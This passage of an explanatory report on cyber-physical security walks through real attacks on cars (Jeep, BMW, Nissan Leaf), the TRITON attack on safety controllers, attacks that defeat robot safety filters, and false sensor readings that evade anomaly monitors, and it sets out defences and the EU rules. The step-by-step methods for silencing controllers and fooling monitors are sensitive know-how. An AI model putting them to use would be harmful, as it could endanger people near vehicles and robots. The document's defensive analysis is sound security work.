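Steering the Jeep took two steps because the parking system switched itself off when false parking commands arrived alongside the real parking unit's messages. The pair first had to silence the real unit with a diagnostic message, which worked only at low speed, and then send the false commands. By contrast, a Toyota Prius they had tested earlier followed whichever braking message arrived more often.

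That limit made a great difference. In a tight turn with a radius of 5.5 m, a car at 5 mph needs a sideways acceleration of

v²/r = (2.2 m/s)² / 5.5 m ≈ 0.9 m/s².

At 60 mph the same turn would need about 130 m/s², far more than tyres can provide, so the car would skid or roll over.

The attack was dangerous even at low speed, since a car without brakes can crush a pedestrian at walking pace. According to a WIRED report summarized in the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), the researchers also disabled the transmission remotely, and the car had to stop and restart before the transmission worked again. Losing the transmission on a motorway could be dangerous even with working steering and brakes.

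Fiat Chrysler released a patch on 16 July 2015 and recalled 1.4 million vehicles eight days later. Sprint blocked the connection that the attack had used. After the patch, the head unit no longer accepted incoming connections. Valasek and Miller did not study the patch closely and don't mention any new check on the microcontroller's firmware, so the microcontroller may still have accepted altered firmware. The carmaker said it knew of no real-world attack on its vehicles.

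In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) doubts that he and Valasek would have continued past the head unit if the microcontroller had verified its firmware. Other researchers were able to reprogram the gateway of a Tesla Model S, the computer that joins the car's networks and decides which messages pass between them, because it did not verify its firmware either. Tesla then added a check. Miller also notes that the Jeep never reported anything to its maker, although he and Valasek attacked it hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times.

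### Steering at speed in 2016

A year later the pair steered the same Jeep at high speed. *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method* (Fowler, 2016) describes videos in which one turn left skid marks and another put the car in a ditch beside a cornfield. The researchers could also slam on the brakes and make the car accelerate.

This time the researchers plugged into the diagnostic port inside the car. Threatpost explains that the real control unit's messages would contradict theirs and make the system shut down, so they had to silence it. They could not do this with a diagnostic command above 5 mph, but a control unit also stops sending messages while it waits for new firmware. According to eWeek, the researchers started an update while the car stood still and then drove off. Apparently nothing ended the update once the car was moving, so the real unit stayed silent. SecurityWeek's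 *Researchers Hijack Jeep's Steering, Brakes, Acceleration* adds that the unwanted acceleration came from a separate attack on the cruise control.

The car seems to have checked its speed only at the start of the update, but it needed to keep checking until the update ended. The steering unit could also have rejected parking commands whenever the wheels were turning too fast for parking. It would need its own reading of wheel speed, because an intruder on the CAN bus can falsify any reading sent over it.

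Fiat Chrysler replied that the attack required prolonged physical access and that the Jeep lacked the previous year's security update. Miller and Valasek thought the update would not have stopped them. They did not show the attack working remotely, so the danger to an ordinary driver in 2016 was probably small. But an intruder using the 2015 remote attack could also send CAN messages, and could have waited for the car to stop at a traffic light. Physical access made the demonstration easier, but the method may not depend on it.

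### TRITON and the key left in "program"

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant's ordinary controllers ran the process, while separate Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric monitored it for dangerous conditions and could shut it down. A robot's main computer and safety controller divide the work in much the same way.

The malware is called TRITON or HatMan. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the office network through the plant's control network to the safety system. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's industrial security team, explains that engineers program Triconex controllers from a Windows computer, which the controllers did not require to prove its identity. The malware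 could therefore imitate the maker's programming software and add its own code to the firmware running in a controller's memory.

A physical key on each controller should have prevented this. The controller accepts new programs only when the key is set to "program", not "run" or "remote". The key was set to "program" during the attack, according to a report by the security firm Dragos cited in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The safety system was also connected to the plant's operations network, against the usual advice.

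Once installed, the malicious code let the attackers read and change the controller's memory and run further programs, whatever position the key was in. Turning the key back would have blocked a new installation through the normal route, but it would not have removed the malware already there. A restart probably would have removed it, because the permanent copy of the firmware was in memory that could not be overwritten, but only until the attackers installed it again.

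The plant shut down because the malware had bugs. The FBI says several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. Safety controllers of this kind have spare processors, constantly test themselves, and are designed to fail predictably. The tests are meant to catch random faults, but in this case they caught the attackers' mistake. ICS-CERT warns against relying on them to do so again, since the attackers may well have fixed the bugs.

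Disabling a safety controller can lead to an explosion only if the process also goes wrong, either by accident or because someone attacks it too. These attackers had already passed through the control network, so they may have been able to attack the process as well. Nobody has shown publicly what they planned. Investigators at the security company FireEye, quoted by TechTarget, point out that a halt command would have been enough to stop the plant. The attackers instead tried repeatedly to install working code, which suggests that they wanted more than a shutdown.

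The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. The attackers later went back to one of the plant's file servers to read about the plant's response, and FireEye found them at a second site (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019, *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*). Schneider Electric released a version that fixed the weakness in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that plants were still using older versions.

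### Gateways that forward repair commands

Many newer cars have a central gateway between the entertainment and driving networks. Researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, examined BMW's gateway in 2017 and early 2018. They released a summary in May 2018 and gave the details in 2019 in *0-days & Mitigations* (Cai, Wang and Zhang). They took over the head unit and the box that connects the car to the mobile network. They could take over the box from hundreds of metres away with a fake phone mast. Neither computer was directly connected to the engine or brakes.

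But BMW collects repair data from its cars remotely, so the gateway forwarded diagnostic messages from both computers to control units on the other networks. An allow-list restricted these messages, but some of the standard ones it let through could restart control units, and one could restart every unit in the car. Most units also responded at normal driving speed. A control unit restarting at 130 km/h is worrying, even though the team did not report steering or braking a BMW. The other effect the team describes, moving the driver's seat, worked only below 6 km/h.

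In 2025 the security company PCAutomotive showed a more complete attack, on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. The head unit, made by Bosch, again had a main chip and a microcontroller for CAN messages. Evdokimov (2025), in *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*, found that this microcontroller, unlike the Jeep's, checked the signature on new firmware during an update and again at every start. The main chip could request only CAN messages on an approved list.

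The microcontroller accepted many kinds of request from the main chip, and the code that handled one kind didn't properly check the request's length. The researchers could also run their own code on the microcontroller, without replacing its firmware, by sending an oversized request. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32058* (2026) rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

The car's gateway was the last barrier. It let messages pass from the head unit's network to the driver-assistance network only if they carried one of 261 labels, out of the 2,048 possible for standard CAN messages. But 256 of those 261 formed a single block that included the labels for diagnostic commands. One such command turned the steering wheel, and others worked the doors, mirrors, horn and wipers. According to Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025), the steering attack worked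 both at a standstill and in motion, though the article doesn't give the speed. The researchers did not gain control of the accelerator or brakes.

The researchers had told Nissan about the flaws in August 2023, but when they contacted Bosch in September 2024, Bosch said it had heard nothing about them from Nissan. A carmaker that buys its separate controller from a supplier also depends on that supplier to fix it, and the fix takes longer if nobody tells the supplier about the flaw.

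Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation* reports that the same researchers' company, now called PCA Cyber Security, took over a Volkswagen ID.4 through Bluetooth. They controlled the heating, wipers and sunroof, but the report mentions no driving functions. Volkswagen says safety was never at risk. The separation may have kept the researchers from the driving functions, or they may not have tried to reach them.

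### What a signature check has to cover

Signed firmware would have been the most valuable addition to the Jeep. The maker keeps a private key and uses it to calculate a signature s for each firmware file F. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so an intruder gains nothing by reading it. The chip should install F only if

Verify(public key, F, s) = true, and version(F) ≥ version installed.

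The second condition matters because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

The BMW and Nissan attacks show how a chip can have such a check and still fall:

- The code that checks the signature can itself have a flaw. In BMW's mobile-network box, a malformed signature overflowed the space reserved for it, and the researchers used this to run their own code.
- The file can change after the check. BMW's head unit verified a set of commands and then ran them from a place where a second process could still replace them. A chip should copy the file into memory that only it can write to, then check and use that copy.
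- A signature protects stored firmware, but the Leaf's microcontroller fell to a bad message while it was running genuine firmware.

The receiving chip also has to make the check itself. If the main computer does it instead, an intruder with root access can report that a forged file is genuine.

### Narrow messages and one-way links

A narrow message format, like the speed and turning rate that Linux sends on the Sant'Anna rover, would also keep out oversized requests. If each of the two values is a two-byte number, every message is exactly four bytes long. The same few lines of code can handle all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible messages, and none can overflow the space reserved for it. The link should have no diagnostic or update commands. Mechanics who need them can use a separate connector that isn't wired to the main computer.

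The FBI recommends a one-way gateway for data that only has to flow outwards, such as a log of the safety controller's decisions. One common type has a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side, so no data can travel back, whatever software either side runs. A robot can use this for its logs but not for movement commands, because those have to travel from the main computer to the safety controller.

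One-way links also have a practical drawback, because the receiver can't request that a lost message be sent again. The sender has to repeat important data, or the system has to tolerate gaps.

### A switch that someone has to turn

During the TRITON attack, the controller's physical key was in the position that allowed changes. The attack is sometimes described as a failure of the key, but it didn't test the key's protection. If engineers leave the key in "program", an intruder can install code at any time. Turning it back after each use would limit this to less than 0.3% of the month, assuming the controller needs two hours of reprogramming a month.

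People forget to turn the key back, and ICS-CERT acknowledges that some plants need to reprogram their controllers fairly often. The FBI recommends an alarm whenever the key is in "program", which makes a forgotten key much harder to overlook. A robot could go further and keep its motors off while its switch allows updates, so nobody could forget the switch for long.

The switch should act on the hardware. If it disconnects the signal that the chip's memory needs for writing, no program can override it. If firmware instead reads the switch's position and allows or blocks writing accordingly, a flaw in that firmware can make the switch useless. Even a hardware switch protects only the stored program, and TRITON changed the copy in working memory. Designers therefore also have to prevent the chip from running code from memory that holds incoming data, which the Leaf's microcontroller allowed.

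### When the intruder legitimately holds the key

Message authentication deals with imitation. The sender and receiver share a secret key K, and the sender attaches a tag to each message:

tag = MAC(K, counter, message).

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that nobody can practically calculate without the key K. The receiver recalculates the tag and drops the message if the two tags differ. The counter goes up with each message, so an intruder cannot record a genuine message and reuse it later.

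Authenticating messages with a key would probably have stopped the 2016 steering attack. The researchers' device on the diagnostic port had no key, so the steering unit would have rejected its false parking commands even while the unit that normally sends those commands was silent.

Message authentication does not protect against a compromised computer that is supposed to send the messages. A robot's main computer needs a key to tag the speed commands it sends to the safety controller, so an intruder with root access can have it send a correctly tagged command to drive into a wall. Keeping the key in a protected chip stops the intruder from copying it and using it elsewhere, but the intruder can still get tags from the chip the same way the robot's own software does. Because the tag only shows where a command came from, the safety controller still has to check whether the command is safe.

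Later models of the Triconex safety controller require a digital signature on new programs, but the signing keys are on the engineers' programming computer. Attackers who control that computer can sign their own programs, so ICS-CERT calls the measure a stop-gap at best. The secret key for a safety controller's firmware belongs on a computer that never connects to the machine or its network.

Shared keys make things worse. If all the control units in a car use one key, an intruder in the head unit can tag messages as the brake controller. Separate keys for each pair of units prevent this, but n units need

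n(n − 1)/2

keys, which is 1,225 for a car with 50 units. Most pairs never need to talk, so the real number is much smaller. Each key should also come with a list of permitted messages, so that the head unit's key is good for changing the volume and worthless for steering. Across a fleet, every machine needs its own keys, which the Unitree robots lacked for their Bluetooth connections.

### The maker's own update channel

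All these barriers depend on trusting the maker, whose servers can often reach every vehicle it has sold. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes an audit of an unnamed carmaker in which researchers found a flaw in a contractor's public website and guessed some weak passwords, which got them into the servers that communicate with the cars. They then used a firmware update command on those servers to install modified firmware on a car's telematics unit, the computer that handles its mobile connection. That gave them access to the CAN bus, the engine and the transmission.

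Kaspersky says an attacker could have switched off the engine or forced a gear change while the car was moving. Kaspersky sells security products, and outsiders can't check the details because it doesn't name the carmaker. The route is still plausible, and it didn't require breaking into the car first.

Two carmakers had a milder version of this problem in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that researchers could unlock doors and start engines in several countries through server flaws, which the companies quickly fixed. The researchers found working administrator passwords in code that anyone could download. The cars presumably accepted the commands as genuine.

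Researchers in Gothenburg studied 413 reported vehicle software flaws from 2022 to 2024 and found that the share in phone apps, websites and cloud servers had nearly tripled in a decade, according to Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026). Some of that increase may reflect where people now look for flaws, since anyone can test a website but a car is expensive.

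Signed firmware helps protect the safety controller from an intruder on the update server only if the signing key is kept elsewhere. The intruder can then send old or damaged files, which the controller rejects, but can't create a new one that it accepts. If the server signs files automatically, whoever controls it can replace the main computer's software and the safety controller's firmware on the same day, even though the two are separate inside the machine.

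Giving up remote updates would be a mistake for most machines, because flaws would go unfixed for longer. Jeep owners had to install the 2015 patch themselves or visit a dealer. Three years later, BMW sent new settings to its cars over the air, which was much quicker for owners. The settings kept remote functions such as door unlocking switched off by default. When a customer requested a function through the app, BMW's server enabled only that function for a moment and then disabled it, which left an attacker very little to misuse between requests.

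The safety controller can use a different update method from the main computer. UN vehicle rules require carmakers to manage the security of their updates, but a maker can also sign the safety firmware with a separate offline key, require two employees to approve each release, and require someone to operate a switch on the machine. At five minutes per robot, updating a fleet of 200 would take about 17 hours of work. Most operators could accept that once a year. Safety firmware that needs a new version every month is probably too complicated for its job.

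## Harm that stays within the permitted limits

Suppose an intruder takes over a hospital robot's main computer but can't reprogram its safety controller, which caps the robot's speed at 1.5 m/s, limits the force of its arm and stops it short of obstacles. The intruder then sends one patient's heart medicine to another. The robot drives at walking pace, touches nobody and sets the medicine down gently. The safety controller is working correctly but never intervenes, because the delivery breaks no limit on speed, force or distance.

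### Safe movements with a harmful purpose

A safety controller compares measurements with permitted values, and none of its sensors can detect whether a robot has the right tablet. A car that takes its passenger to the wrong address also passes these checks, and so does a drone that films through a bedroom window.

Designers can prevent some harmful uses by setting physical limits. The geofence on the Little Bird helicopter, for example, limited where it could fly. A lock on the robot's medicine drawer could similarly keep medicine from the wrong patient by opening only after a separate reader has scanned a matching wristband. But the lock needs a list of who should receive which medicine, and if that list comes through the main computer, the intruder can edit it. Each such check also covers only a mistake that someone anticipated.

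Ma, Guo and colleagues point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) that an instruction can make sense and still be physically dangerous, because words leave out friction, force and timing. They add that individually safe actions can combine into something unsafe. Physical limits on the robot and a program that reviews its plans therefore can't replace each other.

### What tighter limits cost

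Halving the robot's speed cap to 0.75 m/s would cut the energy of a collision by three-quarters, since energy grows with the square of speed. But it would not stop the robot from delivering the wrong medicine. A 300 m delivery would also take 400 seconds instead of 200, and the hospital might need nearly twice as many robots.

For some jobs, any limit that lets the machine do its work also lets an intruder cause harm. An arm that can slice bread can cut a finger, and one strong enough to help a patient out of bed can injure that patient.

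Limits that vary with the situation waste less time than fixed ones. The robot might drive at full speed in an empty corridor and slowly beside a bed. To apply such limits, the safety controller needs trustworthy information about the robot's surroundings.

### Changing a command as little as possible

An optimization-based safety filter adjusts the limit continuously. It replaces the main computer's command with the nearest command that satisfies a safety rule:

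u_safe = the u that minimizes ‖u − u_ref‖², subject to dφ/dt ≤ −λφ.

Here u_ref is the proposed command. The safety index φ is negative while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and positive beyond it. The positive constant λ sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. The inequality is called the control barrier condition, and φ serves as a control barrier function.

Suppose φ is the required distance minus the actual distance, and λ is 2 per second. A robot with 1 m to spare (φ = −1 m) may then approach at up to 2 m/s, and one with 10 cm to spare may approach at up to 0.2 m/s.

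At the limit, φ is zero and may not rise, so the robot may not come any closer. Suppose the robot is 10 cm from the limit and the main computer orders it to move at 1.5 m/s towards a shelf and 0.5 m/s along it. The filter lowers the speed towards the shelf to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The robot keeps working, whereas switching to a backup controller would interrupt its work.

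The guarantee holds only if φ describes the danger correctly and a command that satisfies the rule exists. On a humanoid, any part of either arm can come close to any obstacle, and each pair of arm part and obstacle adds a rule that the command has to satisfy.

### Ordinary requests that led to collisions

In October 2026, Bao, Li and colleagues at Arizona State University and Carnegie Mellon University showed in *Not an Accident* that a user with no special access could defeat such filters. In their method, which they call goal insertion, the attacker asks the robot to do something harmless between two steps of its existing work. In their hospital example, a visitor asks a robot delivering medicine to fetch a glass of water as well.

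The attack counts as successful only under three conditions:

- The robot can complete its original task if nobody interrupts it.
- It can also complete the inserted task.
- It fails at the original task if it does the inserted one first.

The attacker has to know the filter and its settings, the positions of the obstacles, and the robot's next task. Bao and colleagues argue that an attacker could learn the settings by buying the same model of robot and studying it. During the attack, the attacker can only submit requests as any other user would.

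The team tested seven filters in SPARK, a simulation toolkit for humanoid safety. One applies the control barrier condition at all times. Two intervene only once φ reaches zero, and then require φ to fall, either at a fixed rate or at a rate proportional to φ. The remaining four are versions of these three that can relax a rule when no command satisfies every rule. The team found a working attack against every filter in tests with a single obstacle in the room.

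In one case, the robot had to move its right hand from below an obstacle to a point to the left of it, which it could do safely. The inserted request first sent the hand to the right of the obstacle. On the way from there to the original target, the arm hit the obstacle. The filter was already steering the arm away, but the arm was moving too fast to turn in time.

The team then tried one randomly chosen attack per filter on a real Unitree G1. They used only its upper body and a stationary obstacle, because they could match this setup closely to the simulation and because a bad collision could have cost $50,000. All seven failures occurred on the real robot too. This is good evidence that the simulator did not cause the failures, but seven selected cases don't show how often such failures would happen in a hospital.

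To find attacks faster, the team wrote a search tool called SIREN. It tries a batch of inserted targets in simulation, keeps those that came closest to causing a failure, and picks the next batch near them. Bao and colleagues compared it with random guessing, allowing 125 trials per scenario:

| Search method | Attacks found | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 3,277 | 65.5% |
| Random | 1,760 | 35.2% |

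SIREN therefore found 1.86 times as many attacks, not the "three times as many" stated in the paper's abstract. The paper also gives two different numbers of scenarios, 35 in the text and 40 in the results table, and the percentages fit 40. The totals may include robots that got stuck as well as those that collided, because the study treats both as failures.

Bao and colleagues selected scenarios in which they already knew an attack existed, and they say they can't estimate how common such scenarios are. The percentages therefore don't measure how vulnerable humanoids are in general. The result for random guessing is perhaps more worrying, because if a third of random requests cause a failure in a vulnerable scenario, an honest visitor could cause one by accident.

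### Braking too gently, or demanding the impossible

Bao and colleagues trace the failures to the escape rate, the rate at which the filter requires φ to fall once the robot has crossed the limit. An arm can't stop instantly, so φ has to include its speed. A simple version is

φ = d_min − d + kv,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min the required distance, v the speed of approach and k a constant. If the arm decelerates at a rate a, φ changes at the rate v − ka. An escape rate of D therefore requires

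a ≥ (v + D)/k.

Suppose an arm is 10 cm from a shelf and approaching it at 1 m/s when the filter intervenes. With d_min = 5 cm and k = 0.2 s, φ is already 0.15 m. The arm can decelerate at up to 8 m/s², and the filter brakes no harder than the rule requires.

| Escape rate D | Deceleration required at first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 6 m/s² | The arm hits the shelf |
| 0.5 m/s | 7.5 m/s² | The arm turns back about 1 cm from the shelf |
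| 1 m/s | 10 m/s² | No possible command satisfies the rule |

With an escape rate of 0.2 m/s, φ falls exactly as required, but the arm still hits the shelf because the filter lets it slow down too gradually. At 1 m/s, the filter requires more than the motors can deliver. Only escape rates between about 0.4 and 0.6 m/s work here.

The right arm showed the same pattern. Raising the escape rate at first prevented the collision, but raising it further made the filter fail again. At a high setting, the part of the arm nearest the obstacle kept changing, for example from the wrist to the elbow, and at some moments the joints could not move that part away fast enough. The relaxed filters always find a command, but they may do so by weakening the rule that would have prevented the collision.

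These filters also check only the present moment, so they can choose a command that is acceptable now but leads to a position with no acceptable command a moment later. A Simplex monitor avoids this by keeping the robot inside a safety envelope, but engineers can rarely compute one for a robot with so many joints. Bao and colleagues consider it an open research problem to design a filter that always keeps an acceptable command available.

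Slowing the arm down is a cruder remedy, but it helps a great deal. If the arm approaches the shelf at 0.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s, any escape rate up to 1.1 m/s works. However, each movement takes about twice as long.

Bao and colleagues also suggest that robots should refuse new requests during scheduled work. A hospital could adopt this rule today, though its robots would be less convenient to use. The rule would stop the visitor with the glass of water, but not an intruder who controls the scheduling program.

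### What root access would add

The attacker in the study could not command individual joints, change the filter or falsify sensor readings. If the filter ran on the main computer, an intruder with root access could switch it off.

Moving the filter to a separate chip would prevent that, but the intruder could still send the filter any command. The latest command doesn't affect whether a safe one exists, but earlier commands do, because they determine the robot's position and speed. An intruder who controls every joint can probably reach many more of the dangerous configurations than a visitor who can only make requests, such as for a glass of water. Nobody appears to have tested these filters against such an attacker.

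There is still time to do so. According to Bao and colleagues, industry is validating the filters, and humanoids on sale do not yet include them by default.

### False readings for a trusted program

A filter on a separate chip may also depend on the main computer for its measurements. Suppose the required distance is 0.5 m, λ is again 2 per second, and the robot is 0.6 m from a person. The filter should allow an approach at 0.2 m/s. If the main computer processes the camera images and reports 1.6 m, the filter allows 2.2 m/s, even though its program and memory are intact and its arithmetic is correct.

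Arnström and Teixeira (2024) demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum in *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*. Their false readings shifted the estimate of the pendulum's state towards the middle of the safe range, so the filter passed commands that took the real pendulum outside that range. An alarm compared each reading with a prediction, but the false readings stayed within its tolerance. The attacker didn't need to know in advance how the pendulum or the filter worked, because observing the data revealed enough.

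Alarms of this kind work well against sudden changes. A 50 m jump in a drone's reported position, for example, doesn't fit the drone's predicted movement. But a slow drift produces no clear mismatch for a long time, as *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains.

In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on a drone, assuming that TrustZone or a similar technique protects its control and alarm programs but not the sensor readings sent to them. A neural network trained on the autopilot's inputs and outputs supplied false satellite positions that kept the mismatch small. The attack did not need root access.

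In simulation, the built-in alarm of the PX4 autopilot never sounded. The team also used a stricter alarm, tuned to each flight. These are the average distances the drone strayed without setting it off:

| Flight | Reading shifted slowly, by up to 1 m | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | 0.11 m | 77 m |
| Triangle | 0.09 m | 11 m |
| Hovering | Alarm at the start | 18 m |

The stricter alarm was quite good at catching a simple drift but poor at catching one designed to evade it. The team also flew a real drone indoors, using a motion-capture system instead of satellite positions. They had to cut the motors after it deviated by about 1 m because it was nearing the safety net.

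An intruder who relays data in both directions can also hide the attack. If the main computer doubles every movement command on its way to the wheels and halves every speed reading on its way back, the robot appears to behave normally. *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (2024) points out that comparing a robot's behaviour with a model does not work when the attack leaves no visible change. Wiring the motors and sensors directly to the safety controller prevents this attack.

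### How far a slow attack can get

In *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020) tested slow attacks on a wider range of machines. They used eight drone and rover systems, three of them real vehicles, and two alarms that compared each vehicle's movement with a physical model. The attacker could falsify readings but had no root access.

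On routes of 35 to 50 m, the vehicles typically ended up 8 to 15 m off course without triggering an alarm. In simulation, a drone strayed by as much as 160 m over 5 km. The attackers needed data from only five to seven trips to learn what would not trigger an alarm.

The alarms had to tolerate large errors because wind, friction and sensor noise also push vehicles off course. On one real drone, the heading error could total 60 degrees over two seconds before an alarm sounded. Changes such as the start of a landing are even harder to predict. When the team timed larger false readings for the landing, a light drone crashed in four of five flights and a heavier one in two of five.

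Stricter thresholds reduce the harm but cause more false alarms. With one of the alarms, a simulated rover strayed 14 m over a 50 m course, and a much stricter threshold cut this to 4 m. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a monitor designed to catch slow drift in a drone's position raised an alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, double the target rate. Ten runs are too few to measure that rate well, but a delivery company would soon switch off a monitor that made its drones land for no reason on every tenth trip.

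### Sensors the main computer can't alter

The most direct remedy is to give the safety controller a simple sensor of its own. *Perception Simplex* (2022) does this for self-driving cars, with a lidar program that detects whether an obstacle exists without trying to identify it. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

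y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 m, the car would detect anything at least 0.5 m tall at 20 m. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² could then drive at no more than

√(2 × 5 × 20) ≈ 14 m/s (51 km/h),

or somewhat less to allow for reaction time.

When the AI misses such an obstacle, the safety layer makes the car stop completely. This caution can greatly reduce performance even when the AI is working properly. Bansal and colleagues propose two ways to limit this loss, but only one seems suitable against an intruder. In that one, the safety layer sends the AI the limit its plan would break and lets it make a new plan. This is fairly safe because the safety layer checks the new plan just as strictly, though it also needs a deadline in case the AI doesn't send one.

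The other proposal lets the safety layer use the AI's lane detection. The safety proof treats mistakes in lane detection and obstacle detection as separate faults that occur by chance. An intruder on the main computer can falsify both at once, for example by hiding a pedestrian from the AI and moving the lane boundary so that the safety layer ignores the pedestrian too.

A separate lidar would keep a hijacked robot from driving into a wall, no matter how wrong its reported position was. But it wouldn't detect that the robot was in the wrong street, and a drone 15 m off course over open ground might not pass any obstacles.

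Several position sensors can reveal such an error, as long as the intruder controls only some of them. The filter that Tan, Sundar and colleagues describe in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) trusts no single sensor. It works in four steps:

1. Assume that up to s sensors are false, without assuming which ones.
2. For every possible group of honest sensors, check whether their recent readings fit together and fit the drone's physics.
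3. Keep every position that passes as a plausible one.
4. Choose the command nearest to the proposed one that is safe for all the plausible positions.

If one sensor shows the drone 1 m from a forbidden area and another shows it 3 m away, and both readings are physically possible, the filter must allow for the drone being only 1 m away. A slow drift therefore gains the attacker much less than in the experiments by Dash and colleagues, where the attacker only had to evade the alarm. Tan and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a real drone, with two copies of each position and speed reading.

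The number of combinations grows quickly, since one of eight readings can be false in 8 ways and two can be false in 28. Sometimes no command is safe for every plausible position, and the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. The drone then receives a command to stop moving, which an attacker might exploit to keep it from working. If all eight readings pass through the main computer, an intruder who controls it can falsify them all, so duplicate sensors help only if they have separate wiring.

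A designer with few sensors can instead calculate how large an error might remain hidden. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for drones near no-fly zones. Its monitor works out how wrong the drone's estimated position could be without setting off the alarm, and warns if the drone might already be in a forbidden area. The team tested it on a small quadcopter. The method suits slow attacks well. But if the hidden error could be 15 m, the drone has to stay at least 15 m away from every boundary.

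Sensors outside the robot can keep its position error from growing with distance. Radio beacons or ceiling cameras in a warehouse might locate a robot to within half a metre, whether it has travelled 50 m or 5 km. For drone swarms, an outside reference also reveals when an attacker has shifted every reported position by the same amount. The drones can't detect this by measuring their distances from one another, because the reported positions still give the correct distances.

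The position from the outside beacon system has to reach the safety controller without the intruder altering it. A separate radio could carry it, but it is cheaper to send it through the main computer with an authentication tag whose key only the beacon system and the safety controller hold. The intruder can still hold messages back, so the controller needs a rule for when fresh ones stop arriving. For example, if the controller's own wheel sensors drift by 2% of the distance travelled, it could stop the robot after 50 m, when the drift would have added 1 m of error.

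## What standards and laws require

EU and UN rules require makers to assess the risk of an attack and respond in proportion. A separate safety controller is one possible response, but no EU or UN rule clearly requires makers to keep safety functions out of reach of a compromised main computer. Some of the most relevant duties have not taken effect yet.

| Rule | Covers | Status in December 2026 |
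|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines, including industrial robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected hardware and software | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Cybersecurity and software updates of road vehicles | In force |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles | Published, voluntary |
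| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published, voluntary |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related parts of machine controls | Published, voluntary |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Draft, planned for about May 2028 |

### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's main law on machine safety is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and has two sections that deal with attacks.

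Section 1.1.9, "protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. Makers must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them "adequately" against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also record changes to its software.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", but only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". It also requires, without that qualification, that a fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. If current technology does not allow a maker to meet all these requirements fully, the maker must come as close as possible.

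The regulation leaves it to the maker's risk assessment whether to rely on keeping intruders out or to add an independent limit on the motors, on the assumption that an intruder will eventually get in. For example, a company might want to sell a humanoid in the EU whose Linux computer controls the motors without any such limit. After the published attacks on Unitree's robots, the company could hardly call root access unforeseeable. But it could fix the Bluetooth flaw, sign its software and switch off unused services, and then argue that intruders can no longer get in.

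The rules on stopping come closer to requiring separation. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone gives the stop command, and the emergency stop must work at all times, in every operating mode. On the G1 that the Siemens team adapted, an intruder with root access could discard the stop message. A strict inspector might find that this design breaks the rule. The maker could reply that the rule concerns operating modes rather than intruders, or invoke the exemption for machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. No authority has had to decide yet, because the regulation does not apply until January.

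Some engineers already read the law more strictly. Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs* reports on a talk by Sylvie Mbayin, who leads product cybersecurity at Danfoss Power Solutions, a maker of parts for mobile machinery. Mbayin reads the law as requiring makers to ensure that an attack can never disable, bypass or manipulate safety functions. That is a good design goal, but the legal text requires less.

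Makers of most machines can also declare compliance themselves. The regulation lists the types that may need an outside assessor, and humanoids as such are not on the list. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning and keep changing their own behaviour. Separately sold safety controllers are also on the list, but their makers can avoid outside assessment by fully applying suitable official standards.

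### A standard still in its final vote

The standard EN 50742 is meant to fill in the details. The European Commission's draft minutes of an April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), give October 2026 as the target for publication. The standard was still in its final vote as of 5 October, when IBF Solutions last updated its page *Planned standard for protection against corruption*.

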